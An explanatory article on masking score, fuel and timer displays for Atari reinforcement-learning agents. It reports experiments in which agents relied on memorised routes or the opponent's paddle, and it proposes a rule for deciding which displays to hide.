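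Some masks make parts of the HUD unreadable even if it stays in. The Assault code allows up to six score objects, three life objects and one health object. An object mask would leave all of them legible. A binary mask would turn each score digit into a white box, so the network could learn how many digits the score has but not what they are. It could still count the lives, because each icon would have its own box. It could read the health gauge only if the box grew and shrank with the level instead of always covering the whole gauge.

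Bank Heist is a good test of whether a missing fuel gauge hurts agents, because the player drives a getaway car and has to refill its tank by entering a new city. The results show no sign of such harm. Agents scored higher with three of the four masks than with the ordinary image. The exception was the object mask, with which they scored 876, compared with 1,330 for the binary mask. But the object mask preserves at least as much of any listed gauge as the binary mask does, so something other than the gauge must explain the difference between those two scores.

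Seaquest was not among the 12 games, but Delfosse and colleagues later tested OCCAM agents on it. Agents with object masks scored 1,656, those with class masks 1,832 and those with planes 2,013. These scores are close to the 1,836 of the PPO agent that saw the ordinary image and trained five times as long. Agents with binary masks scored only 732. The oxygen bar probably doesn't explain their low score, since a class mask fills in the bar's box just as completely. Binary masks also make divers, which the player has to touch, look the same as sharks, which the player has to avoid. None of these agents scored high enough to suggest that it surfaced regularly, so the results can't show how much the oxygen bar helps.

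None of these comparisons isolates the effect of hiding the display, because OCCAM also removes the background. In Amidar, the masked agents scored slightly lower than the ordinary one. If the masks hid the score, this difference might be relevant to the false-score experiment, but the loss of other scenery could equally explain it. Comparing two agents with the same kind of mask, one with the HUD listed as objects and one without, would isolate the display's effect.

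### How River Raid agents managed without the banks

The River Raid results show that an agent can score well even when a mask hides information it needs. The player flies a jet along a winding river and crashes if the jet touches the banks. OCCAM's masks removed the river, but the masked agents scored about 8,000 points, slightly more than the agent that could see it. Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the river's course by playing the game.

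That knowledge no longer helped when they replaced the winding river with a straight one of constant width. The masked agents' scores fell by 63% to 67%, while the PPO agent with the ordinary image lost only 15%. A deep Q-network that could see the banks improved from 8,987 to 13,066, so the straight river was not harder for every agent. The masked agents had apparently memorised where it was safe to fly.

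The same could happen with a hidden fuel gauge in River Raid, where the jet has to fly over depots to refuel. If the depots always come in the same order, an agent can memorise when to refuel, or take fuel at every opportunity, and hiding the gauge won't lower its score on the original game. An experimenter could test for this by making the jet burn fuel faster than in training. An agent that reads the gauge might adapt, while one that had memorised a refuelling schedule would run out of fuel.

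An agent's need for a display also depends on what else it receives. Suppose a platform game shows the player's speed as a shade of grey in a corner of the screen. A network that receives one frame at a time needs that patch, because without it a player standing at the edge of a pit could look the same as one running towards it, and only the running player can clear the gap. A network that receives four frames at a time can work out the speed from how far the player moves between them, so hiding the patch should matter much less.

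### A cue that no display mask removes

Hiding the display also can't prevent an agent from relying on the wrong object in the playing field. In Pong, the opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The height of that paddle is a good guide to the ball's height, so an agent can return the ball by following the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse and colleagues tested for this by freezing the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The ball moved as before, so an agent that tracked it should have done no worse. The table shows the average final margin, which can range from 21 for a perfect win to −21 for a complete loss.

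| Player | Ordinary opponent | Opponent that freezes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deep Q-network | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 |
| PPO with class masks | 19 | 3 |
| PPO with planes | 19 | 17 |
| PPO with a list of object positions | 19 | −20 |
| Human players | −15 | −12 |

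M-DQN and i-DQN are later versions of the deep Q-network, and IMPALA is an actor-critic agent with a deeper network. Five of the six agents that learned from ordinary images went from winning to losing heavily, while human players, who were poor at Pong, did slightly better against the frozen opponent. Painting over the score would not have affected this shortcut.

The size of the effect depends on the test conditions. Blüml and colleagues' C51 agent, which came from the same public collection of trained models, still beat the frozen opponent by 18 points with sticky actions off, and by about 1 with them on. The paddle clearly matters to many Pong agents, but a single margin is a poor measure of how much.

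OCCAM's masks keep the opponent's paddle, which is an object like any other, so it is surprising that they helped. Blüml and colleagues also hid the opponent completely, and every masked agent still won by 21 points. They suggest, but did not directly test, that networks learn whichever useful feature is easiest to extract, and that removing the background makes the ball easier to pick out. The agent with a list of positions received the ball's coordinates and still lost almost every point, so clean information about the objects isn't enough. An agent can therefore stop relying on a cue that remains visible, and it can also keep relying on progress cues after a mask has covered the clock.

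### A rule for choosing what to hide

A rough test of whether an agent needs a display is to compare two moments that are identical to the network except for the display's reading. If the best action differs between them, the policy needs the display. If the best action is the same but the expected return differs, only the value estimate needs it. If neither differs, the display only records past reward, and hiding it does not reduce a well-trained agent's performance.

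Let d be the display's reading and x the rest of the network's input. The policy needs the display if the action that maximises Q*(x, d, a) changes with d, where Q* is the return under the best possible play. Seaquest's oxygen bar meets this condition, because the submarine should stay down when its tank is full and rise when it is almost empty.

**Lives** only keep a record when each death ends the training episode, as it does by default in Stable-Baselines3.

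If only game over ends the episode, discounting makes the best move depend on the number of lives left. Suppose a risky move earns 5 extra points but carries a 20% chance of death, and the agent expects a discounted return of 40 if it survives. With several lives left, it can also expect about 40 after a death, because a new life starts almost at once. The risky move is then worth about 45, compared with 40 for playing safe. On the last life, the risky move is worth only 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 37, so the agent should play safe.

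Without discounting, the difference disappears. If every life brings another 40 points on average, a death always reduces the expected total by 40, and a 20% risk of death reduces it by 8. The move gains only 5, so the agent should refuse it however many lives remain. Unlike an agent trained with discounting, a person trying to get the highest total score could therefore ignore the counter in this example.

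**A timer** matters to the policy when the game ends at zero and the player can act differently as time runs short, as the driver can in Pardo and colleagues' queue. A clock that only counts up is of little use in a game where speed is always good. Sonic's timer is close to this case, but its ring counter matters because a player with no rings should be more careful. If the rule holds, covering the timer and leaving the rings visible should help on new levels at least as much as blacking out the whole scoreboard. Song and colleagues covered both, so their experiment can't confirm this.

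Enduro's counter falls with every point the agent earns, but the policy needs it to judge how much risk to take late in the day. A simpler test that hid any display that changes when the agent earns reward would therefore wrongly hide this counter.

Even the score can affect what a player should do. Seaquest awards an extra life every 10,000 points, so when remaining lives matter, a player just short of the next award has reason to value small gains more than usual. This effect is probably too small to justify showing the score to an agent, but it means that whether a display only records play or gives the agent information it needs depends on the rules of each game.

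Experimenters also have to apply the rule to each network separately. A reward model could use Enduro's counter as a shortcut, but the policy trained on the reward model's predictions still has to meet the quota. An experimenter should therefore hide the counter from the reward model and leave it visible to the policy.
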